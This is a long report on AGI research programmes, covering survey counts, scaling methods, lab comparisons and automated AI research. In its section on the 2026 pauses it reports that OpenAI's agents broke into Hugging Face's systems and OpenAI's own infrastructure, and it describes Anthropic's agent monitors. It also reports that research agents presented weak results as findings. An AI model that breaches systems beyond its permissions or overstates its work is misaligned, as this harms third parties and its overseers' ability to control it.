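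The mix of projects changed more than the total number. Academic projects fell from 21 to 15, mainly because their leaders moved to other work or retired. SNePS, a project at the State University of New York at Buffalo with publications going back to 1969, ended this way. Projects at private corporations rose from 32 to 39. The researchers thought this might mean long-term AGI research was starting to bring in short-term profits, or merely that interest in all kinds of AI had grown.

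A search in early October 2026 found no later survey of this kind, so nobody seems to have a current count of AGI programmes. PitchBook's *2024 Emerging Space Brief AGI Research* (2024) tracks venture-capital deals in AGI research rather than programmes, and it would miss most universities and the in-house laboratories of large companies.

The 2020 list is out of date for large companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none. By 2025 Amazon had an AGI research lab, whose head, David Luan, appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

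### Four criteria and four hard cases

An AGI programme, in most of these cases, is an organised, continuing research effort whose stated or evident aim is AGI or an equivalent goal under another name. One could test for this by checking what an organisation says its aim is, whether its research design requires generality, whether the work continues over years, and whether it has the staff, money and computing power to make progress.

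Stated aims are poor evidence of AGI research, though they are easy to check. Besides the 72 projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 that claimed to focus on AGI or something related but showed little or no sign of working on it. Most were small companies. Some may have been doing the research in private, but the researchers suspected that others used the term to attract attention. The incentive to do so has probably grown since. According to Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025), AGI has gone from a fringe idea to a "rallying cry" for leading laboratories and now appears in their marketing.

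Some organisations do AGI research without announcing AGI as their goal. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) says Microsoft and Meta were doing research similar to that of the companies whose stated goal was AGI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the developers who described AGI as their goal. A count based on stated goals would therefore have added Meta between the two papers, whether or not its research had changed.

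Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is harder to classify by its public statements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI". According to the website Keep the Future Human, he hasn't explicitly said he wants to build AGI, although many people would agree that what he describes is equivalent to it. *From Principles to Rules* nevertheless lists Anthropic among the developers that call AGI their goal. The disagreement doesn't matter much for a count, because Anthropic has been training general-purpose models for years and its aim is evident from that work.

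Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of his own company, objects to the concept of AGI. He thinks human intelligence is specialised and shouldn't be called "general", but he does want to build machines with human-level intelligence. His work would qualify under the 2020 rule, which includes human-level intelligence among the qualifying goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a small project for 2017, BasicAI, that described its goal that way. This seems right, because a machine that can match people at most of what they do needs generality, whatever its designer calls it.

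Unlike the big companies, small academic projects on cognitive architecture (how the parts of a mind, such as memory, perception and reasoning, fit together) have clear aims but hardly any resources. AERA, at Reykjavik University, meets every criterion for an AGI programme except resources. In 2020 it aimed "to both understand the mind and build a practical AGI system" and had about 5 to 15 staff.

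ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a less clear case. It is a theory of human cognition with software for simulating it, and its website described it purely as academic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted it but excluded 4CAPS, another model of cognition from the same university, because they judged it to be neither AGI nor research and development. It is hard to draw a firm line between the two, and a stricter count would probably exclude both as psychology.

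If a project needed a certain level of resources to count as an AGI programme, AERA would be excluded, along with most of the 72. That seems too strict, because a small group with little money might still find the right approach, a possibility the researchers themselves mention. It makes more sense to count such projects and record their size.

Nvidia supplies chips to most of the large AI developers and probably affects the pace of AGI research more than any small project does. But selling equipment to people who are trying to build AGI is different from trying to build it. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded Intel's Loihi chip for the same reason as IBM's. Nvidia also does AI research, and a team there could qualify separately, as Microsoft Research AI did within Microsoft. The count would still exclude the chip business, along with a lot of what the field depends on. *An International Agreement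 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the most relevant AI hardware companies employ around a million people, though perhaps only a few thousand of them are crucial researchers.

### Why counting projects is a weak measure of maturity

Each project counts once, whatever its size. Some of the smallest in 2020 appeared to be one person's hobby, while the largest had more than 100 full-time staff and extensive computing power. Fifty-three of the 72 projects were in the two smallest size classes, with about 15 staff or fewer. Only four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss effort to simulate the brain.

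The term "project" covers different kinds of things, from an entire company (DeepMind) to one project within Facebook's AI research group (CommAI). Microsoft bought the Canadian company Maluuba in 2017 and later absorbed it into its own research group in Montréal, which reduced the count by one even though the team had only changed employers.

The field has become so lopsided that one Google model, Gemini 1.5, involved more people than nearly all the AGI projects of 2020 combined. The 68 projects below the "large" class that year would have employed about 985 people in total if each had the most staff its class allowed. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 contributors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The comparison is rough because the size classes are approximate and many people listed in such a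 report contribute only part of their time.

The same paper estimates that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers in total. The group that matters most may be much smaller. Luan, of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

Money and computing power are concentrated too. Bloomberg Government reports that American and Chinese technology companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, chips and talent in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases on the industry, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and laboratories. A count of programmes does not reflect this concentration. It would fall far more if fifty one-person projects closed than if two of the largest developers stopped, even though closing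 the small projects would not affect the most expensive research.

The number of AGI projects can stay nearly flat while the field advances. The surveys' total rose from 70 in 2017 to 72 in 2020, and Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the field had changed little. In those years OpenAI went from its first GPT model to GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends. The researchers said that a project's ability to build AGI mattered more than its size, but they couldn't judge ability from public statements, so they used size as a rough substitute.

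It is unclear whether the number of programmes should rise or fall as a field matures. Many small projects with different designs may mean that nobody knows what works, or that the tools have become cheap enough for anyone to try. On Gartner's scale, a mature technology has several dominant vendors, so a falling number could suggest progress. It could also mean that only a few companies can afford the computing power, and they could all be wrong about how to build AGI.

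## Programmes that scale up general-purpose models

The largest AI developers describe their goals differently but mostly share a research method. They train a general-purpose model on a huge amount of data, train it further on tasks, and connect it to tools so it can work for hours. They also increasingly use it to help build the next model.

### The shared method

Training starts with pretraining. A neural network receives a passage of text and estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training software then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability it gives the actual next token. The error, called the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Grammar, facts and some kinds of reasoning help predict the next token, so the network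 learns them.

Developers kept building bigger models because the loss falls predictably. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the estimated error that would remain however large the model, because text is never fully predictable. Doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data shrinks the third by about 18%. But training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling both quadruples the work. Each further improvement therefore costs much more than the last, which is a large part of why these companies need so much money. The formula also predicts only how well a model guesses text, not which abilities it will have at a given loss.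 People who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI tend to focus on that gap.

A pretrained model imitates its data, including the mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead trains it on the results of its own attempts. This is easiest when a program can check the result, such as a maths answer or code that must pass tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described its version in its January 2025 paper on the R1 model. In simplified form, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the program scores each 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, each correct one ends up with about +1.7 and each wrong one with about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones.

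If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Researchers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model can do only sometimes, and a reliable way to mark the answers. DeepSeek had both in mathematics. During this training, its experimental model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a 2024 American school competition.

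Developers can also use more computation when the model answers a question. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or answer the same question many times and return the most common answer. With no further training, R1-Zero's score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question.

Engineers turn such a model into an agent by putting it in a loop. The model writes a command, a program called a harness runs it and sends back the output, and the model decides what to do next. An agent can search the web, edit files, start an experiment or launch other agents to do parts of the job. Long tasks are harder because the agent also has to remember its instructions, notice when an approach has failed and keep track of time and money.

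The last step is to use these agents for AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the model doesn't mention this contribution.

### Nine developers compared

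OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's refers to "advanced AI", which fits Amodei's dislike of the term AGI. Several others now use the term "superintelligence". Zuckerberg used it in his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, as did Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in his 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has named both AGI and superintelligence as goals.

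The table uses the companies' own statements where possible. The resource figures come from announcements, technical reports or the press, and **all are unaudited**.

| Developer | Aim | Next stated step | Distinctive bet | A figure for its resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Agents that do AI research | $1.4 trillion computing plan (2025) |
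| Anthropic | "Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Outside evaluators working inside the company | AI-led research under close monitoring | About 30,000 agents at work at any one time (August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | A "universal AI assistant" (2025) | Language models combined with automated search for better algorithms | 1,135 contributors to Gemini 1.5 (2024) |
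| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | No date in the 2025 letter | AI that serves individuals' own goals | $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI (2025) |
| xAI | "Understand the true nature of the universe" | No date in its 2023 founding statement | Building very large computing sites quickly | About 200,000 chips at its Colossus site (2025) |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Expert-level AI for medicine | Systems with limits on their autonomy | Stake of about 27% in OpenAI (2025) |
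| Safe Superintelligence | "A safe superintelligence" | The same; its 2024 plan had no earlier product | No commercial distractions | $2 billion raised at a $32 billion valuation (2025) |
| DeepSeek | "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" | No date in that motto | Cheap training and openly published methods | 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 (2024) |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | AGI, then superintelligence | AI that acts on its own, and later improves itself | Freely downloadable models and its own cloud business | 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI (2025) |

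These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's, for example, covers the training of one model but not the experiments that came before it. Several figures are more than a year old and probably out of date.

Some of these organisations fit the group better than others. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research. His company still needs large amounts of computing power, but it isn't relying only on bigger models. Google DeepMind has long combined neural networks with search. In its AlphaEvolve system, a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

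The companies use similar methods and have reached similar results. Stanford HAI (2026), a Stanford University institute that publishes a yearly AI index, reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494, OpenAI's 1,481, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. By the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

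If everyone can copy the method, a company could pull ahead by getting AI to do the research faster than people can. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about this.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's timetable is the most specific in the table. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman announced in an autumn 2025 livestream that the company aims to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

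On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would also be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI still wants it to work under human supervision, on both deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

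The September claim is hard to check because OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark, such as a success rate on a list of tasks fixed in advance. The definition mentions tasks of a few days, but the result OpenAI spelled out for its longer tasks covers work that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of that length. The definition allows for this, because an intern works under direction, but a very helpful supervisor could therefore make a mediocre system appear to meet the definition.

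A second report followed on 18 November. In OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, the company estimated how often agents completed a task on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after OpenAI said it had built the intern, its agents were finishing only about a third of the day-long tasks without help, but that rate had nearly tripled in seven months.

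The averages cover kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents do worse at some kinds of programming than at writing reports, even though programming is where reinforcement learning has the clearest checks. Code inside a large company has to work with a lot of other code, and passing a few tests doesn't guarantee that.

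OpenAI warned that some of the improvement in these numbers may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. When researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. Researchers who trust an agent may also give it harder work, which would lower the rate. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

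Researchers' use of the agents rose sharply between mid-August and October. The median researcher went from using a little over $600 worth of AI a day to $2,400 worth, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and use at the 90th percentile rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. In mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In answer to separate survey questions, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

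All this shows that researchers find agents useful, but not how much faster the research is going. Ten agents that try the same failed idea use ten times as much computing power as one but make no more progress. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's time. It also notes that its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but had much more computing power than in 2025.

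A better test is whether the agents come up with ideas. OpenAI sorted its agents' output with an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. By August the agents were doing more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what they wrote.

The November report also looked at where the ideas behind particular models came from. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers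 on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

That is a real change in two months, but the evidence for it is a few people's recollections of conversations. Other researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that someone has to check before it goes further. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

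In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam cites OpenAI's figures as evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Many of those forecasts extend a trend in time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam argues that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work because software must be able to grade them. He finds that the time horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

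He is right that working data should count for more than benchmarks here. But the 80% threshold is demanding, and five months is a short period. If researchers gave agents harder tasks as their trust grew, the agents could also have improved more than his comparison suggests.

### How much of its research Anthropic says Claude leads

Anthropic measures the share of its research work at each level of automation. In September 2026, the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the laboratories divide their computing power.

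It built a prototype "R&D Automation Index" for the first of these, using a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3 it "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, plan a solution, then build, test and deploy it, all without a person involved.

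By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

At AL4, a person still makes the request and supervises the work, but a reader could easily take the level's name, "Leads", to mean that Claude decides what Anthropic investigates. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary writes that the company's work "is driven by" Claude, which goes a little beyond the definition of AL4.

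The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides its work into pieces and how much weight it gives each one. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. The models could err in either direction, for example by crediting Claude with work that an engineer had quietly corrected, or by missing work that left no written record. The jump from under 1% to 26% is so large that rating errors probably don't explain all of it, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

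Anthropic's figure also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers chose to give them, whereas Anthropic estimated how much of all its research falls into each category. A laboratory could have a high success rate and a low automation index if its staff delegated only easy tasks.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

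Writing eight times as much code doesn't make a project progress eight times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding takes up 60% of a project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.1 times faster. Even instant coding would make the project only 2.5 times faster.

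Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. It compares these abilities to the stages of an employee's career. New staff do tasks that others have specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and work out the approach, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. A system that could design its own successor would also need to decide which problems are worth working on.

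Such a system would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one with little or no human help. Anthropic considers three possible futures, according to The Decoder. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because chips or energy run short. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people stay in charge, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and believes it is currently on the path where people keep control.

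Outsiders have had some access to the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The evidence was thin for a risk that Anthropic takes seriously. Claude already scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, one of whom never directly answered the crucial question.

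METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could reasonably be read in more than one way, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. So even people who saw the confidential data couldn't say with much precision how much AI was speeding up the research, and nobody outside can fully check their reasoning.

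### An independent test on unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues, based mainly at Princeton University and the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether agents could handle a whole research question. They saw problems with the two usual ways of testing this.

One approach is to give agents a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run, and have software score the result. Agents do well on such tasks. For instance, Anthropic had nine Claude agents work on using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, a safety problem that two human researchers had also tried. The agents did better than the researchers, although the human effort was limited. But much of research consists of choosing a hypothesis, deciding what would count as evidence and recognising when to start again, and no simple score measures how well agents do these things.

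The other way is to submit AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop. But reviewing is very noisy. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and Kirgis and colleagues say the results imply that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes.

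In their alternative, the "shadow evaluation", they took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so no agent could look up the answers. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model use, additional credits for running experiments, its own computer and open access to the web. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

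The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections. One got 2 out of 6 overall and the other got 1, and the reviewers were confident in their verdicts. One paper's highest category score was 3 out of 4, for originality. The reviewers objected mainly to poorly justified choices of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that they couldn't tell what mattered.

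Much of the explanation is in the logs. The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches close to the authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results too weak to mean anything, and presented them as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed course after that. They also spent less than half of their model budget, although they could see how much was left and had instructions to use it.

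The researchers had told the agents to get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, and dozens of rounds of these reviews never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. They also ignored length limits, so neither submission would have met the conference's formal requirements.

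Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness to check whether their own software had caused the failures. Nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question, although the papers' faults seem too basic for bias to explain the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers. Their current result is good evidence about the models of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about later ones.

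This result is compatible with OpenAI's milestone. OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks for a person who sets the priorities and checks the results, and the agents in this test were competent at such work. They failed at what OpenAI wants its 2028 system to do. Reinforcement learning has worked best where software can mark the answer, and nobody has an equally easy way to mark a decision to abandon a week's work. Continuing the present trend in task length therefore won't be enough to meet the 2028 target. Agents also have to acquire judgement, either from some new kind of training or as a by-product of improving at everything else.

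### The 2026 pauses and the calls to slow down

Agents that can do research can also take actions that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down a service used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.

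It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while some other research continued under stronger controls. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns.

More restrictions followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. From then on, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments. OpenAI reported that over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class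 models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total shrank by only about 2%.

The episode matters for any plan to slow AI down. Chips are expensive and can be used for almost anything, so researchers who can't use them for one model will use them for another. That may still improve safety if the other models are less dangerous. But a rule that restricts only the most advanced model will slow a company's overall research by less than it cuts that model's training. OpenAI says that discussions about pace should cover what happens to the freed computing power.

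The incidents have changed OpenAI's methods more than its goals. The company says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and has expanded its monitoring. Staff time spent on documented safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September, rising faster after July. Yet in September the company repeated the March 2028 target and said it was making strong progress. It also wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. The two positions are consistent, because an automated researcher under human supervision would fall short of full self-improvement, but building one would bring full self-improvement much closer.

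In June, Anthropic said that it would slow down or pause only if the other leading laboratories verifiably did the same. It reasoned that one company stopping alone would change who leads the field and achieve little else, which is plausible given how close the leading models are. Because of this condition, Anthropic's commitment has no effect until someone works out how to verify a pause, and OpenAI's figures on computing power suggest that this would be difficult.

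In September Amodei went further and called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports that Altman also favoured a slower pace, but that he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies could manage it themselves. Zuckerberg said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. According to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, about 1,337 laboratory employees, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Safe Superintelligence, signed a statement asking the American government to help pace AI progress.

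Anthropic committed to letting several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It has also published some figures on oversight. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. In a sample week in July, around 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work.

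In the autumn, the companies were still releasing new models and delegating more research to them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It was the first OpenAI model for which the company's pretraining researchers shared credit for the ideas with an AI.

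## Programmes that seek another route

Some researchers expect the method behind these models to fall short of AGI however much money goes into it. They disagree about what is missing. Some want machines to learn how the physical world behaves, some want them to write small programs to solve unfamiliar problems, and some want them to learn from their own actions instead of human text. A fourth group, which was using the name AGI before OpenAI or DeepMind existed, wants to design the parts of a mind and make them work together.

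### The AGI Society

In about 2002, when most AI researchers were working on narrow problems, Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book on machines with broad, humanlike intelligence. Shane Legg, a former colleague, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but it hadn't caught on. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which now runs one of the largest AGI programmes.

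Goertzel and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, helped organise a workshop in 2006 and the first AGI conference, in Memphis in March 2008. The AGI Society holds the conference every year and has its own journal. The 2025 conference took place in August at Reykjavik University, the home of AERA.

The AGI community was small in its early years. A survey at the 2009 conference got 21 replies, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Its members have never agreed on a single design, but most think researchers should aim for generality from the start and ask what a mind needs. The large companies adopted the term "AGI" but not most of the community's designs.

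### Predicting the world in abstract terms

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had no product or research result of its own at that point, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out, so investors were paying for LeCun's reputation and the work he and his colleagues had done at Meta.

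LeCun accepts that language models write code well and will become more useful. He doesn't think they will lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from words and have no direct contact with the world those words describe. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he also criticizes them for lacking lasting memory and not learning from new experiences.

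His alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an environment, including the effects of the machine's own actions. AMI Labs argues that the obvious way to build one, training a network to generate the next frame of a video, works poorly because so much sensor data is unpredictable. A network that has to draw every leaf on a windy day uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter.

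LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers that represents the scene. A second network, the predictor, takes that representation and an action and estimates the next representation. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

‖F(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

Here z_t is the representation at time t, a_t is the action and F is the predictor. Because the encoder is learning too, it can lower the error by leaving out unpredictable details. It could also bring the error to zero by giving every scene the same representation, which would be useless. Researchers therefore add a second term that keeps the representations spread out.

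To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries out sequences of actions inside the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Working with representations takes much less computation than generating frames. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models took about 16 seconds to plan each action, against about four minutes for a comparable system that generated pixels, though 16 seconds is still slow for a robot.

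AMI's researchers have since tackled longer tasks. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below it. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The top model planned the route in large steps, the first of those steps became the goal for the model below, and the bottom model selected the leg movements. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning.

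The higher levels kept track of the robot's position and lost the details of its legs, as LeCun's hypothesis predicts. Scoring plans in an abstract representation and dividing up the journey both seem to matter. With the first alone, the robot succeeded 21% to 31% of the time. When the researchers divided up the journey but used one representation throughout, it did a little over half as well as the full system.

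The other results were more mixed. A fourth level lowered the success rate in the maze to 63%. Three levels did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. In object-handling tasks, the higher levels discarded little detail. Zhang and colleagues found that useful abstraction appeared only where some things changed much faster than others, as the robot's legs did compared with its position. If most real environments lack such differences in speed, a central part of LeCun's argument is in doubt.

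World models may also need scale. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as training computation grew, much as it does for language models. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with over 10²² operations, could plan tasks that involved moving objects. On a real robot, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding. The work was done at Meta, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) credited it to AMI. The same outlet reported that Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's senior researchers, had joined LeCun's company.

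LeCun disagrees with the large developers mainly about what to scale. JEPA has produced advances in robot planning, but nothing yet that resembles general intelligence. JEPA would look much less necessary if language or video models learned to control robots equally well at a similar cost.

### Searching for programs

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, thinks intelligence is the ability to handle new problems efficiently. He created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, then started Ndea, a laboratory that describes itself as "entirely focused" on AGI. Its first goal is to combine deep learning with program synthesis.

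Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits a set of examples. For a grid puzzle, the program might be "find the largest shape, turn it and paint it red". An explicit program has two advantages over a neural network's guess. A computer can check it against every example, and a correct program works just as well on a grid of a different size. Program synthesis may also need only two or three examples, whereas neural networks usually need many.

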